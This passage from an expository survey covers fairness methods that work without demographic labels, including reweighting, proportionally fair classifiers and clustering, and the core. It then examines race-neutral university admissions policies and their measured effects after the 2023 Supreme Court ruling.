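Even VFair guarantees little to small groups. Its individual losses on COMPAS had a standard deviation of about 7 on the table's scale, so a group making up 5% of people could in principle have an average error of 53, more than twice the overall figure. In another test, the researchers divided people at random into 4, 10 or 20 groups, and VFair nearly always had the smallest gap between groups. This test is fairly easy, though, because large random groups tend to have similar results under any model.

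The gains were also smaller when the model had to make yes-or-no decisions. A prediction that falls from 0.9 to 0.7 changes the loss but not the decision, so it doesn't affect accuracy. Two of the datasets had few positive cases, so the researchers measured performance on them with the F1 score, which combines the share of positives a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. VFair cut the largest gap in F1 score from 6.9 to 5.8 points on Adult and from 19.4 to 14.4 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

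### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Developers continue to look for ways to train for the worst-off users without group labels, partly because correction methods that rely on those labels don't work when the labels are missing. In Tomar's audit, the label-based methods became ordinary training once he hid every label.

*Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a method intended to make adversarial reweighting less sensitive to noise. It uses each person's *gradient*, the change to the model that would reduce its error for that person. The gradient reflects both the person's features and the model's error for them, and Luo and colleagues argue that it tracks demographic groups better than the features alone. The method links people with similar gradients and averages their weights, so a single mislabelled case can't get a very large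 weight unless its neighbours do too. The researchers report better fairness than five other methods on three public datasets, with only a limited loss of accuracy.

*Grad2Fair* (2026) extends this idea to networks, such as people linked by friendships. It avoids guessing each person's demographic group, because wrong guesses can make a model less fair. But the average difference in gradients between demographic groups varied considerably across datasets, so the signal may be weak in the data a developer is using.

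Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, train a model that sorts people into groups it forms itself, together with a separate classifier for each group, instead of using one model for everyone. They want each group to do at least as well with its own classifier as with a shared one or another group's. They tested the method with two, three and four groups, and removed the sensitive attributes from the features.

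Using two separate classifiers instead of one shared classifier shrank the largest accuracy gap between groups by 2.9 percentage points on the Adult dataset, 7.9 on rearrest data and 10.3 on violent reoffending data. Cai and colleagues don't make clear whether these gaps are between racial groups or between the groups their method created. If they are between the method's own groups, the results don't show that accuracy became more equal across races. On the violent reoffending data, an older method that used demographic labels cut the gap by 14 points. The developer must also choose the number of groups, and the method needed a penalty to stop it from putting nearly everyone in the same group.

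The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* by Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) concludes that improving results for the worst-off doesn't necessarily improve parity, although some studies find that it can help with equalized odds. It also warns that in classification the "least advantaged group" may consist mainly of misclassified cases. Neither DRO nor its successors have solved this, because without group labels they can use only errors and features.

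Some results for methods "without group labels" still depend on labels for tuning. A developer has to choose settings, such as how strongly to reweight and when to stop training, and many researchers choose them by checking accuracy for each group. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) distinguishes in its comparison tables between methods that use labels for training, those that use them only for tuning, and those that don't use them at all. A company without labels couldn't tune a method this way and might get worse results than the published ones. It also couldn't measure how its groups fared afterwards, a limitation that Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge for their own method.

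## Proportional fairness: a guarantee for every possible group

*Fair for All* (Krishnaswamy, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) gives a useful guarantee even to the group made up of everyone a model gets wrong. Its classifier decides partly by chance, so nobody is certain to be misclassified. Distributionally robust optimization offers that group no useful guarantee.

The guarantee for each group depends on how accurate the best available classifier would be for that group alone. This is meant to avoid levelling down. If one group is inherently harder to classify, a rule that equalizes error rates may make the model worse for the easier group without helping the harder one.

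### The classifier

The designer starts with a set of available classifiers, such as all linear rules on certain features. The set must include the reverse of each classifier, which makes the opposite decision about everyone. For each decision, the system draws one classifier at random, with fixed probabilities. A person's utility $u_i$ is their chance of a correct decision, and the designer picks the probabilities that maximize

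$$\sum_i \log u_i.$$

This is alpha fairness with α = 1, applied to accuracy instead of places or money.

In the paper's example, an employer assigns candidates to one of two jobs. Test A perfectly predicts the right job for one sex (say, men) and test B does so for women, but the employer doesn't know anyone's sex. The two tests agree for half of the men and half of the women. If the employer uses only test A, the decisions are right for all the men and half the women. With equal numbers of men and women, the proportionally fair classifier uses each test half the time, which gives both sexes an accuracy of 75%. Overall accuracy is also 75%, the same as with test A alone.

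The parity depends on having equal numbers of men and women. If 80% of the candidates are men, the sum of logarithms is highest when the employer uses test A 80% of the time. Accuracy is then 90% for men and 60% for women, compared with 100% and 50% under test A alone. Overall accuracy falls from 90% to 84%. Women do better than under ordinary training, but the gap is still 30 points.

### The guarantee and its proof

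Suppose a group makes up a share *p* of the population, and the best available classifier for it has an accuracy of *A*. Krishnaswamy and colleagues prove that

$$\text{accuracy for the group}\ge p\,A^2.$$

For a group of 20% whose best classifier is 90% accurate, the guaranteed minimum is 0.2 × 0.9², or 16.2%.

The proof begins with a small change to the probabilities. At the maximum, using some classifier *h* slightly more often can't raise the sum of logarithms. If $u_i(h)$ is 1 when *h* is right about person *i* and 0 when it is wrong, this means that

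$$\sum_i\frac{u_i(h)-u_i}{u_i}\le 0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\sum_i\frac{u_i(h)}{u_i}\le n.$$

Suppose *h* is always right for a group of *pn* members. Each member contributes $1/u_i$, and these terms sum to at most *n*, so the average of $1/u_i$ in the group is at most 1/*p*. An ordinary average is never below the harmonic average, so the group's average $u_i$ is at least *p*.

If the best classifier for the group is right about a share *A* of its members, the people it classifies correctly make up a share *pA* of the population. By the previous step, the proportionally fair classifier's average accuracy on them is at least *pA*. Even if it is wrong about everyone else in the group, its accuracy on the whole group is at least *A* × *pA*, or *pA*².

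### Why the promise is so weak

For yes-or-no decisions, tossing a coin would give every group an accuracy of 50%, so the guarantee improves on that only for groups that make up more than half the population. It is more useful when there are many possible decisions, since a random choice among 20 categories is right only 5% of the time.

The guarantee is weak because it covers every possible group. Any classifier splits the population into the people it gets right, a share *p*, and the people it gets wrong, a share 1 − *p*. The reversed classifier is right about everyone in the second group. If these are the only two classifiers and the designer uses the original with probability *q*, the groups have accuracies of *q* and 1 − *q*. These can't both exceed the groups' shares, because each pair adds up to 1. So no method can always guarantee every group that has a perfect classifier an accuracy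 above its share of the population.

In this example, the proportionally fair classifier sets *q* equal to *p*. A group that makes up 20% of the population then gets an accuracy of 20%, well below the 50% it would get from a coin flip.

Real groups are often less opposed than this. Suppose one classifier is right about Ann and Bob, and another is right about Bob and Carl. Using each classifier half the time gives Ann and Carl 50% accuracy and Bob 100%, so all three get more than the guaranteed one third.

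### A stronger promise for fewer groups

Many subsets are too complicated to matter in practice, so Krishnaswamy and colleagues also propose BeFair, a method covering only groups that a linear rule on the features can separate from everyone else. For each of these groups, BeFair's classifier may make more errors than the group's best classifier by at most a set allowance.

Like the method of Kearns and colleagues, BeFair trains a classifier through a game between a learner and an adversary. The adversary searches for a group and an alternative classifier that would serve that group much better, and the learner then gives the group's members more weight. Because the search is approximate, it may miss such a group.

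The researchers tested both methods on the Adult and COMPAS data after removing race and sex. They used an approximation of the proportionally fair classifier because the exact version takes too long to compute. The approximation is based on a method for electing committees. Each round adds the classifier that is right about the most people, giving less weight to people whom classifiers from earlier rounds already classified correctly.

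| Method | Accuracy on Adult | Accuracy on COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (logistic regression) | 83% | 75% |
| Proportionally fair classifier | 78% | 64% |
| BeFair | 79% | 70% |
| BeFair, allowing each group 10% more errors than its best classifier | 80% | 71% |

Compared with ordinary training, BeFair cut the largest excess of errors in any group by about half on COMPAS and a third on Adult. With the 10% allowance, the remaining excess was about 1% of the dataset. For a group making up 5% of the data, that could be 20 percentage points of accuracy. BeFair therefore protects small groups less than large ones, much as the size-weighted rule does.

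The proportionally fair classifier far exceeded its guaranteed minimum on most subsets, and came close to it only on large subsets that were easy to classify. It also spread its errors more evenly than BeFair did between people who were easy to classify and people who were hard to classify. Krishnaswamy and colleagues measured this on subsets chosen by difficulty, so the results don't show whether gaps between racial groups or between the sexes shrank. As elsewhere, a correct rejection counts as a success.

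### The core

The inequality in the proof also gives a guarantee that economists call the core. Suppose a town of 100 people has €100,000 for public projects. Any 30 residents have a claim to €30,000 of it. If they could spend that sum on something each of them prefers to the town's whole plan, they have a justified objection. A plan is in the core if no group of any size has such an objection.

Ebadian, Freeman and Shah (2024), in *Harm Ratio*, define the core for decisions that people can't divide up like money by scaling utilities instead. A group with share *p* has an objection if some other outcome satisfies

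$$p\times\text{new utility}\ge\text{current utility}$$

for every member, with at least one member strictly better off. For a single person, the core guarantees at least 1/*n* of the highest utility that any outcome could give them. For the whole population, it means that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

A proportionally fair outcome is always in the core. If a group had an objection, each member's new utility would be at least 1/*p* times their current one, and more than that for at least one member. These ratios would add up to more than *pn* × 1/*p* = *n*, but by the inequality above, the total over the whole population is at most *n*. For the classifier, this means that no group of 20% could make all its members better off by taking control of 20% of the decisions and accepting that every other decision would be wrong.

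The core also avoids comparing utility between people, a long-standing problem in welfare economics. It compares each person's utility only with their own utility in another outcome, so multiplying one person's utilities by ten doesn't change which outcomes are in the core. The zero point still matters, and Ebadian and colleagues suggest measuring each person's utility from the worst outcome they could get.

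Under mild conditions, a proportionally fair outcome exists whenever the planner can mix outcomes, for example by lottery or by dividing a budget. A town that has to build parks in fixed places can't mix outcomes, so the core may be empty.

### Proportional clustering

*Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Chen, Fain and colleagues, 2019) applied the core to clustering, the task of choosing *k* centres to represent *n* people. The centres could be parks, and each person wants one as close as possible. Any group of *n*/*k* people has a claim to one centre, and the group can object if some possible site is closer to each member than that member's nearest chosen centre.

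In one of their examples, a third of the population lives in a large suburb and a third lives in each of two dense towns, which are close together but far from the suburb. Minimizing the total distance to three parks puts two in the suburb, where distances are large, and leaves the towns to share one. But because each town has a third of the people, the residents of a town without its own park can object. The core gives the suburb and the two towns one park each. If one of the towns is home mainly to an ethnic minority, the core protects that minority even though the planner has no data on ethnicity.

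Sometimes every arrangement leaves some group with an objection. Suppose six people live in two distant villages of three and there are three parks, so any two people have a claim to one. At least one village gets no more than one park, and its possible sites are at these distances:

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Bob | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Carl | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If the park is at site 1, Ann and Bob can each halve their distance to it by moving it to site 3. Ann and Carl would then move it to site 2, and Bob and Carl would move it back to site 1.

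Researchers therefore look for clusterings that come close to the core. For instance, a clustering is within a factor of 2 of the core if no entitled group can cut every member's distance by more than half.

Chen, Fain and colleagues guarantee a factor of 1 + √2, or about 2.41, with an algorithm called Greedy Capture. It grows a circle around every possible site at the same speed. When a circle contains *n*/*k* people who are still unassigned, the algorithm opens a centre there and assigns them to it. The circles around open centres keep growing, and the algorithm assigns any unassigned person they reach to that centre.

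To see where the factor comes from, suppose an entitled group wants a centre at site *y*, and the group's farthest member lives at distance *r* from *y*. The algorithm would have opened *y* by the time the circles reached radius *r*, unless another centre had already captured a member of the group. If that member lives at distance *d* from *y*, switching to *y* would improve their distance by a factor of at most *r*/*d*. The farthest member is at most 2*r* + *d* from the other centre, so their distance would improve by a factor of at most 2 + *d*/*r*. As *r*/*d* rises, the first limit rises and the second falls. The two limits are equal at 1 + √2, so at least one of the two people can't improve by more than that factor.

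### When a core clustering exists

The best possible factor depends on how distance is measured and where centres can be placed. A factor of 1 means that a solution exactly in the core always exists.

| Setting | Smallest factor that is always achievable |
|---|---|
| People and centres on a line, or on a network without loops | 1 |
| Any network, with at least half as many centres as people | 1 |
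| Straight-line distances in two or more dimensions, with centres anywhere | Between 1.155 and 2 |
| Any distances, with centres possible wherever people live | 2 |
| Any distances and any list of sites | Between 2.151 and 2.414 |

The first three rows come from *Proportionally Fair Clustering Revisited* (Micha and Shah, 2020). On a line, the solution is to go from left to right and open a centre at every (*n*/*k*)th person.

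The last two rows reflect work from 2026. For seven years, the range for any distances and any sites had been 2 to 2.414. *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Cookson, Deltl and Oh, 2026) raised the lower end to 2.1508 with a computer search. Two months later, *Optimally Selecting Representative Agents from a Metric Space* (Cookson, Deltl and Oh, 2026) settled the case in which centres can go wherever people live, proving that a factor of 2 is always possible even if every group larger than *n*/(*k* + 1) has a claim to a centre.

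OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6-Sol generated that proof. It couldn't solve the whole problem at first, but it solved the version with one centre, and the researchers then prompted it to extend the idea. The proof starts by allowing fractions of centres, as if a town could put half a park in one place. A 1967 theorem by the economist Herbert Scarf guarantees that some fractional arrangement is in the core. The next step is to draw around each person the smallest circle that contains more than 1/(*k* + 1) of the total. The method then goes through the circles from smallest to largest and opens a centre at each person's home unless their circle overlaps one already chosen.

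The chosen circles don't overlap, so there are at most *k* of them. Anyone whose circle wasn't chosen has a centre within twice that circle's radius. No entitled group can cut all its members' distances by more than half, because it could then also have improved on the fractional arrangement, which is impossible. There is still no known fast way to find the fractional arrangement.

These results assume that people care only about centres. When they care about who else is in their cluster, the core can be much harder to reach. *Proportional Fairness in Non-Centroid Clustering* (Caragiannis, Micha and Shah, 2024) gives an example with four people and two groups. Ann wants to be paired with Bob, Bob with Carl, and Carl with Ann, and nobody wants to be with Dan. Whoever ends up with Dan can always persuade one of the others to form a new pair, and relaxing the core by any finite factor does not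 prevent this.

A weaker condition, *fully justified representation*, is always achievable. It allows a group to object only if every member would be better off than the group's best-off member is now. If people care only about the distance to their farthest cluster-mate, the core can be approximated within a factor of 2. *The Core in Max-Loss Non-Centroid Clustering Can Be Empty* (Bredereck, Deltl and colleagues, 2025) showed that the exact core may not be achievable.

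Results on real data seem better than the worst-case guarantees. *Unifying Proportional Fairness in Centroid and Non-Centroid Clustering* (Cookson, Shah and Yu, 2025) studies people who care about both the centre and the other members of their cluster. Its algorithms guarantee the core only to within a factor of 3, but on real datasets they came close to the exact core, with only slight losses on the usual clustering objectives. These losses can be larger when people care only about centres. Chen, Fain and colleagues found that proportionality was compatible with minimizing squared distances on some datasets but conflicted with it on others.

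### Shared interests and unequal outcomes

The core protects groups whose members want the same thing. It doesn't equalize outcomes between groups, and it may not even represent them in proportion to their size.

In *Proportionally Representative Clustering*, Aziz, Lee and colleagues (2023) give a counterexample with 11 centres, 10,000 people at one point and 1,000 at another. The large group should get ten centres and the small group one, in proportion to their numbers. But giving one centre to the 10,000 and ten to the 1,000 is also in the core, because everyone has a centre at distance zero and so nobody has an objection.

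This happens because the core depends only on each person's nearest centre. That may be reasonable for a facility that never gets crowded. But if the centres are seats on a citizens' panel, a group with one eleventh of the population would hold ten of the eleven seats. Aziz and colleagues propose a stronger condition that requires large, tightly clustered groups to get several nearby centres, in proportion to their size. Their algorithms can always meet this condition while staying within a constant factor of the core.

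Distances can also be very unequal. Another example from Chen, Fain and colleagues has six people and three centres. Two people live at one point, two live at another point nearby, and the other two each live alone, very far from everyone else. Each pair has a claim to a centre, so the core puts one at each of the two nearby points. That leaves one centre for the two isolated people, so one of them is extremely far from any centre. If the pairs shared a centre instead, two people would travel a short distance and everyone else would have a centre at home.

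Chen, Fain and colleagues count this robustness to outliers as an advantage, and it does avoid the tendency of distributionally robust optimization to put too much weight on a few unusual cases. It is much less attractive when the outliers are people who need a hospital, because their needs then have little effect on the result.

Each individual does get some protection. Kellerhals and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Fairness in Clustering*, proved a general link between the core and a person's distance to their neighbours, for cases where centres can go wherever people live. If a clustering is within a factor of 2 of the core, nobody is more than three times as far from a centre as the radius of the smallest circle around them that contains *n*/*k* people. The guaranteed maximum distance varies from person to person, because this circle is small in a dense district but may be very large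 in a remote place.

A protected group can therefore be large enough to deserve a centre and still have no claim to one. Suppose a city has five parks, and 20% of its residents belong to an ethnic minority. If they all live in one district, they can object to a plan whenever an unused site would be closer to every one of them than their nearest park. If they live in small pockets around the edge of the city, every pocket may be far from a park, but no single new site would be closer for all of them. The planner would have to compare the minority with everyone else to find the resulting gap in average distance.

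## University admissions that do not consider race

Whether members of a minority live near each other or are spread out also matters in American university admissions. Several states barred universities from giving applicants an advantage for their race, and since 2023 the ban has covered the whole country. Many universities still wanted racially mixed classes, so they turned to rules that apply to everyone and name no racial group. The results are probably the largest body of real-world evidence on how such rules affect groups.

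### How close these rules come to a welfare criterion

A preference for applicants from poorer families comes closest. Chen and colleagues' planner ranks applicants by the welfare gained from selecting them. When the benefit *a* is small compared with the base utility *u*, that gain is roughly $a\,u^{-\alpha}$, so the planner is in effect ranking people by

$$\log a-\alpha\log u.$$

A university that adds points to an academic score for each step down in family income uses a rule of the same form, with the size of the bonus in place of α. The comparison is approximate, because an academic score measures how well someone did at school rather than how much they would benefit from being admitted.

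Percentage plans resemble a welfare criterion only indirectly. They guarantee admission to the top students at every high school in a state, regardless of whether those students are poor. A surgeon's daughter who ranks first at a poor rural school gets the guarantee, while a poor student who just misses the cutoff at a wealthy school doesn't.

Under holistic review, trained readers give each application a single score without using fixed weights. They can allow for obstacles the applicant has faced, but nobody can say what value of α their scores correspond to.

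### When priority for the poor favours a group

Suppose groups X and Y have 1,000 applicants each. Half of X and a quarter of Y are poor, which makes 750 poor applicants. A lottery that gave all applicants an equal chance would select both groups at the same expected rate. If a university instead offers 150 places by lottery to poor applicants only, each of them has a 20% chance. On average, 100 members of X and 50 of Y get in, so the expected selection rate is 10% for X and 5% for Y.

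Ranking poor applicants by test scores can reverse this. If 10% of X's poor applicants and 40% of Y's score above the cut-off, 50 members of X and 100 of Y get in, and Y's overall admission rate is now twice X's.

| How the university fills the 150 places | Selected from X | Selected from Y |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery among the poor | 10% | 5% |
| Highest scores among the poor | 5% | 10% |

The two groups are level when Y's poor applicants pass at twice the rate of X's. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 200 points, a difference in averages of about 100 points is enough to double the pass rate. At a university that takes only 2% of poor applicants, about 60 points is enough, because the same difference in averages has a larger effect on the ratio of pass rates near the top of the range. The most selective universities should therefore find it hardest to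 reach racial parity this way.

Most universities would fill only some of their places by such a rule. Suppose a university has 200 places, and ranking everyone by score would give X a quarter of them. The university would have to move roughly 120 places to the poverty lottery to give X and Y the same selection rate. If only a tenth of Y were poor, moving about 86 would be enough. Parity depends on how closely poverty tracks group membership, which the rule's designer can't choose.

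In this example, the correlation between being in X and being poor is 0.26. The real figure may be similar. *Affirmative Action and Its Race-Neutral Alternatives* (Bleemer, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.28 between belonging to an underrepresented minority and having a family income below the state median among University of California applicants.

### The Texas top-ten-percent law

A federal appeals court ended race-based preferences at public universities in Texas in 1996. The state responded with the best-known percentage plan. According to The Journalist's Resource, the law guarantees a place at most of the state's public universities to students who graduate in the top 10% of their high school class and meet some other requirements.

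The plan changes the racial mix of admitted students only if schools differ in their own racial mix, so integrating a state's schools would weaken the plan's effect. Suppose there are 1,000 students in each of two groups, X and Y, and a single ranking of all 2,000 by grades would put 5% of X and 15% of Y in the top tenth. If X and Y attend entirely separate schools, the plan guarantees admission to 100 students from each group, which is exact parity. If every school has the same mix of X and Y and similar students, it guarantees admission to about 50 from X and 150 from Y, the same as the single ranking.

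Percentage plans guarantee admission to the top students at each school, so they should recover more minority enrolment where schools are more segregated, as they were in Texas. The Journalist's Resource cites work by Marta Tienda and Sunny Niu, who found that Black and Hispanic students at the top of their class there came disproportionately from schools where minorities were the majority. But *College Enrollment Patterns After SFFA v. Harvard* (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research as finding that percentage plans recovered the least minority enrolment in states with highly segregated schools. One possible reason is that top students at isolated schools are less likely to apply or to meet the other requirements.

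Bleemer cites a model-based estimate that the plan raised minority enrolment in the University of Texas system by only 1.7%.

The groups named in a percentage plan are high schools. The plan guarantees places to the same percentage of each school's graduates and gives racial groups no guarantee. Somebody also has to choose the percentage and decide which universities must honour it. Demand for the University of Texas at Austin grew so high that the university had to cap the number of students it admitted under the plan.

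### What happened in California

California offers a better comparison because its public university tried several policies in turn. Voters banned racial preferences in 1996, and the ban took effect with the class that entered in 1998. Bleemer studied University of California records of 2.2 million in-state applicants from 1994 to 2021. "Minority" here means Black, Hispanic and Native American students.

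To measure racial preferences, he compared minority applicants with others who had similar grades and test scores, in the three years before the ban and the three years after. Before the ban, minority applicants to Berkeley and UCLA, the two most selective campuses, were 30 to 40 percentage points more likely to get in. After the ban, that advantage fell by two thirds. He also compared minority students' share of enrolment before and after the ban, and estimates that the preferences had raised their numbers by about 20% across the university, or 850 students a year, and by over 60% at Berkeley and UCLA. He treats 20% as a lower bound because some campuses may have begun phasing out the preferences early.

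The university introduced its first percentage plan in 2001, for the top 4% of each high school. Bleemer compared students just above the cut-off for the guarantee with students just below it, who were otherwise similar. At four mid-ranking campuses, the guarantee raised minority applicants' chances of admission by 20 to 50 percentage points. Yet it added less than 4% to minority enrolment across the university. Most students well above the cut-off would have got in anyway, and Berkeley and UCLA gave eligible students little or no advantage.

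About half of even this effect came from letters telling students they qualified, which encouraged more of them to apply. In 2012 the university widened the plan to the top 9% but stopped sending the letters. Only Merced, the least selective campus, still gave students near the new cut-off a large advantage, and Bleemer found no measurable effect on enrolment at any campus.

Six campuses adopted holistic review between 2002 and 2012. One study compared each campus before and after the change with campuses that had not yet switched.

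| Policy | Effect on minority enrolment | Effect on students with below-median family income |
|---|---|---|
| Racial preferences, until 1997 | At least +20% | About +2% |
| Top 4% of each school, 2001–2011 | Less than +4% | At most +1.4% |
| Top 9% of each school, from 2012 | None measurable | None measurable |
| Holistic review | About +7% at each campus that adopted it | None, or a slight fall |

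The figure for holistic review overstates the gain for the university as a whole, because many of the extra students would otherwise have gone to another of its campuses. The figure is also uncertain, with an estimate for 2017 of 7.6%, plus or minus 5.1 points.

The ban cost poor students few places, as the last column of the table shows, because the minority students who lost places had family incomes only slightly lower than those of the students who replaced them. This was true even though minority applicants in 1997 had a median family income of $36,000, against $64,000 for other applicants. The weak link between minority status and income also limits how much minority applicants would gain if places were set aside for poor applicants, since many of those places would go to students outside the minority groups.

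After the ban, minority applicants still had some advantage over others with similar academic records. Bleemer suggests that campuses gave weight to other characteristics that correlate with race. If they did so to admit more minority students, they had still chosen which groups to help, even though the rule didn't mention those groups.

He expects the alternatives to work less well in states whose universities care less about diversity than California's do. But none of the alternatives gave a strong preference to applicants for being poor, so California's experience doesn't show how much such a preference could achieve.

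### Simulating a strong preference for disadvantage

Few colleges have tried such a preference on a large scale. Reardon, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *What Levels of Racial Diversity can be Achieved with Socioeconomic-Based Affirmative Action?*, therefore simulated a market of 40 colleges with 10,000 new students each year, of whom 15% are Black, 20% Hispanic, 5% Asian and 60% white. Each student has an academic score and a measure of family resources. The scores have a mean of 1000 and a standard deviation of 200, on a scale like that of the SAT, the main American admissions test. The resource measure combines income with parents' education and occupations. The researchers based the links between race, resources and scores on a national survey of students due to finish high school in 2004.

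In the simulation, students choose where to apply, colleges admit the applicants who look best to them, and students enrol at their favourite among the colleges that accept them. Better-off students send more applications, judge their chances more accurately and can polish their records. The simulation runs for 15 years without admissions preferences and then 15 years with them, and the results are averages over the last five years.

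The benchmark is a racial preference of 260 points for Black and Hispanic applicants at the top four colleges, an amount the researchers estimated from real admissions in 2004. They then replaced it with a bonus of 50, 100 or 150 points for each standard deviation by which an applicant's family resources were lower. The largest bonus is about five times the corresponding preference in real admissions at the most selective colleges, which was only about 30 points.

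Even that version did not bring Black and Hispanic enrolment up to the benchmark. To gain 260 points on a competitor, an applicant would have to be more than 1.7 standard deviations poorer, and the average resources of large groups usually differ by much less. A well-off Black student gets no advantage over an equally well-off white student. The bonus did bring more poor students into the top colleges, which is what a welfare criterion would aim for.

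Reardon and colleagues got close to the benchmark only by adding recruitment that made the top colleges more attractive to Black and Hispanic students. The strongest bonus with moderate recruitment produced nearly 80% of the benchmark's Black enrolment and slightly more than its Hispanic enrolment. Matching both required the strongest version of each policy. This combination names racial groups again, in recruiting instead of admissions. It would also be expensive, since the colleges would have to give financial aid to many more students.

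The simulation also shows why results at one college can be misleading. When the top four colleges used preferences of either kind, similar colleges just below them became less diverse, because the top four had taken students who would otherwise have attended those colleges.

### Enrolment since the 2023 decision

On June 29, 2023, the Supreme Court ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had violated the Constitution by considering race in admissions. The decision in effect applies to private and public colleges across the country. Applicants may still write about how race has affected their lives, and colleges may consider that if it bears on the applicant's character or abilities. The first students admitted under the new rule entered in fall 2024.

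Bloem and colleagues linked the test records of more than 12 million students to college enrolment records. They counted a college as highly selective if it had accepted fewer than a quarter of its applicants before the pandemic. The table shows the share of each group's college entrants who went to a highly selective college. The minority group here also includes Pacific Islanders.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
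|---|---|---|
| Underrepresented minorities | 3.84% | 3.14% |
| Everyone else | 6.19% | 6.17% |
| Ratio | 0.62 | 0.51 |

By this measure, the groups were far from demographic parity before the ruling and moved further from it afterwards. Among students with the same test scores, however, the gap generally narrowed. The share of minority students with an SAT score of 1500 who entered one of 12 elite "Ivy Plus" colleges fell from 25.6% to 18.8%, closer to the share for other students with that score. If test scores determine who is "qualified", the ruling moved these colleges towards equalized odds and away from demographic parity. But scores are a poor measure of who is qualified if the same score reflects more ability in a student who had fewer advantages, and the narrower gap is then weaker evidence that admissions became fairer.

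Problems with a new federal financial aid form might also have kept some students away that year. To separate the two effects, Bloem and colleagues compared colleges that had to change their policy with colleges that didn't, mainly public ones in nine states with earlier bans. Relative to this second group, the minority share of new students fell by 4.8 percentage points at the Ivy Plus colleges and by 4.0 points at other highly selective ones.

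The share of new students from lower-income neighbourhoods rose by just under 1 percentage point at both types of college, which suggests that the colleges gave poorer applicants somewhat more preference than before. This preference seems to have protected some minority students. At the Ivy Plus colleges, minority students from higher-income neighbourhoods fell by 3.7 percentage points as a share of new students, while those from lower-income neighbourhoods fell by less than 1 point. But the shift towards poorer students was small. Among students with SAT scores of at least 1400, the Ivy Plus colleges enrolled about 60 more from lower-income neighbourhoods and about 450 fewer minority students.

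Snider (2026), in *The Impact of the 2023 Students for Fair Admissions v Harvard Decision*, found a similar racial pattern in federal data but the opposite pattern on income. At highly selective private colleges, the Black share of new students fell by 1.8 percentage points, or nearly a third, and the Hispanic share by 1.7 points, compared with less selective private colleges. The share of students with Pell Grants, the main federal grant for low-income students, fell by 1 point at the same colleges.

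The two studies use different comparison groups and different measures of income. More students also became eligible for Pell Grants in fall 2024. If less selective colleges gained more of the new recipients, selective colleges would appear to have fallen behind in enrolling poor students even if they admitted no fewer than before. Neighbourhood income is an imperfect measure of family income, because a rich family can live in a poor area. Neither study suggests that poor students gained nearly as much as minority students lost.

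Many of the students who missed out on the most selective colleges enrolled at other colleges. Black and Hispanic first-year enrolment rose by 6% at state flagship universities, according to The Hechinger Report's *After affirmative action takeaways and puzzles from college admissions data*, although Black enrolment fell or stayed flat at 20 of the 50. A rule can therefore leave overall college attendance much the same while changing which groups reach the colleges that offer the best prospects.

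The decline at elite colleges continued into a second year. Bloomberg's *College Diversity Drops Again as Trump Ramps Up Scrutiny* (2026) covers 27 of these colleges. Between fall 2023 and fall 2025, the share of Black first-year students fell at 25 of them, and the share of Hispanic first-year students fell at 21.

Figures for fall 2026 are more mixed. The Black share fell from 12% to 10% at Yale but recovered from 5% to 8.4% at Princeton, as Muir (2026) reports in *Black Enrollment Falls for Third Straight Year*. At Harvard it fell from 11.5% to 9.3%, having been 18% in 2023. Harvard now calculates these shares only from students who state their race, which makes its longer trend hard to interpret. For its latest class, Harvard also recruited for the first time through QuestBridge, a charity that matches talented low-income students with top colleges. The share of the class eligible for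 Pell Grants stayed at 21%.

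## Equal welfare, unequal groups: the objection from anonymity

The admissions figures would not show which groups lost places if researchers and colleges had not counted students by race. Alpha fairness is anonymous, so if the students who gained places had the same utilities as those who lost them, total welfare would not have changed.

Suppose 100 applicants, 50 in group X and 50 in group Y, compete for 50 places. Everyone has a utility of 2 if selected and 1 if rejected. A planner could give 25 places to each group or all 50 to X.

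| | 25 from each group | All 50 from X |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities (α = 0) | 150 | 150 |
| Sum of logarithms (α = 1) | 34.7 | 34.7 |
| Utility of the worst off (infinite α) | 1 | 1 |
| Inequality index of order 2 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Selection rate in group Y | 50% | 0% |

Either way, fifty people have a utility of 2 and fifty have 1, so every anonymous welfare function ranks the two selections equally. A planner can therefore exclude Y completely and still maximize welfare. The selections differ only in where the inequality falls, which is entirely within groups in the first case and entirely between them in the second.

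Anonymity has a good rationale: nobody's welfare should count for more because of who they are. Speicher and colleagues list it among the appealing properties of an unfairness measure.

The problem also arises without exact ties, which are rare. If a place is worth 0.99 to members of Y instead of 1, alpha fairness gives all 50 places to X at every α. Giving half of them to Y would lower the total benefit by only 0.5%.

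### Lotteries and equal chances

The simplest fix is to break ties by lottery. If the planner draws 50 of the 100 names at random, Y gets between 20 and 30 places 97% of the time. The chance that either group gets nothing is about 1 in 5 × 10²⁸. The draw needs no group labels, but it doesn't guarantee parity, and the result would fail the four-fifths rule almost a third of the time. It also doesn't help with near-ties, because the planner holds a draw only when the gains are exactly equal.

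A stronger repair applies the welfare function to people's expected utilities before the draw. Chen and colleagues already use expected values for what happens after selection, such as the risk of default, and this repair uses them for selection too. Someone with a 50% chance of a place has an expected utility of 1.5. At α = 1, equal chances for everyone give a total of 100 × log 1.5, or 40.5, compared with 34.7 if X is certain to get every place. Equal chances give higher welfare at any α above 0.

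This also works for near-ties. The table shows how many of the 50 places Y can expect as a place becomes less valuable to Y's members but stays worth 1 to X's.

| Value of a place to members of Y | Lottery for exact ties only | Expected utilities, α = 1 | Expected utilities, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 24.7 | 24.9 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 22.2 | 24.3 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 18.8 | 23.3 |
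| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 17.2 |

The planner can still work without labels and needs only an estimate of what a place is worth to each person. At α = 1, Y's chance of a place is exactly four fifths of X's when the value is 0.9, so the gap satisfies the four-fifths rule up to that point.

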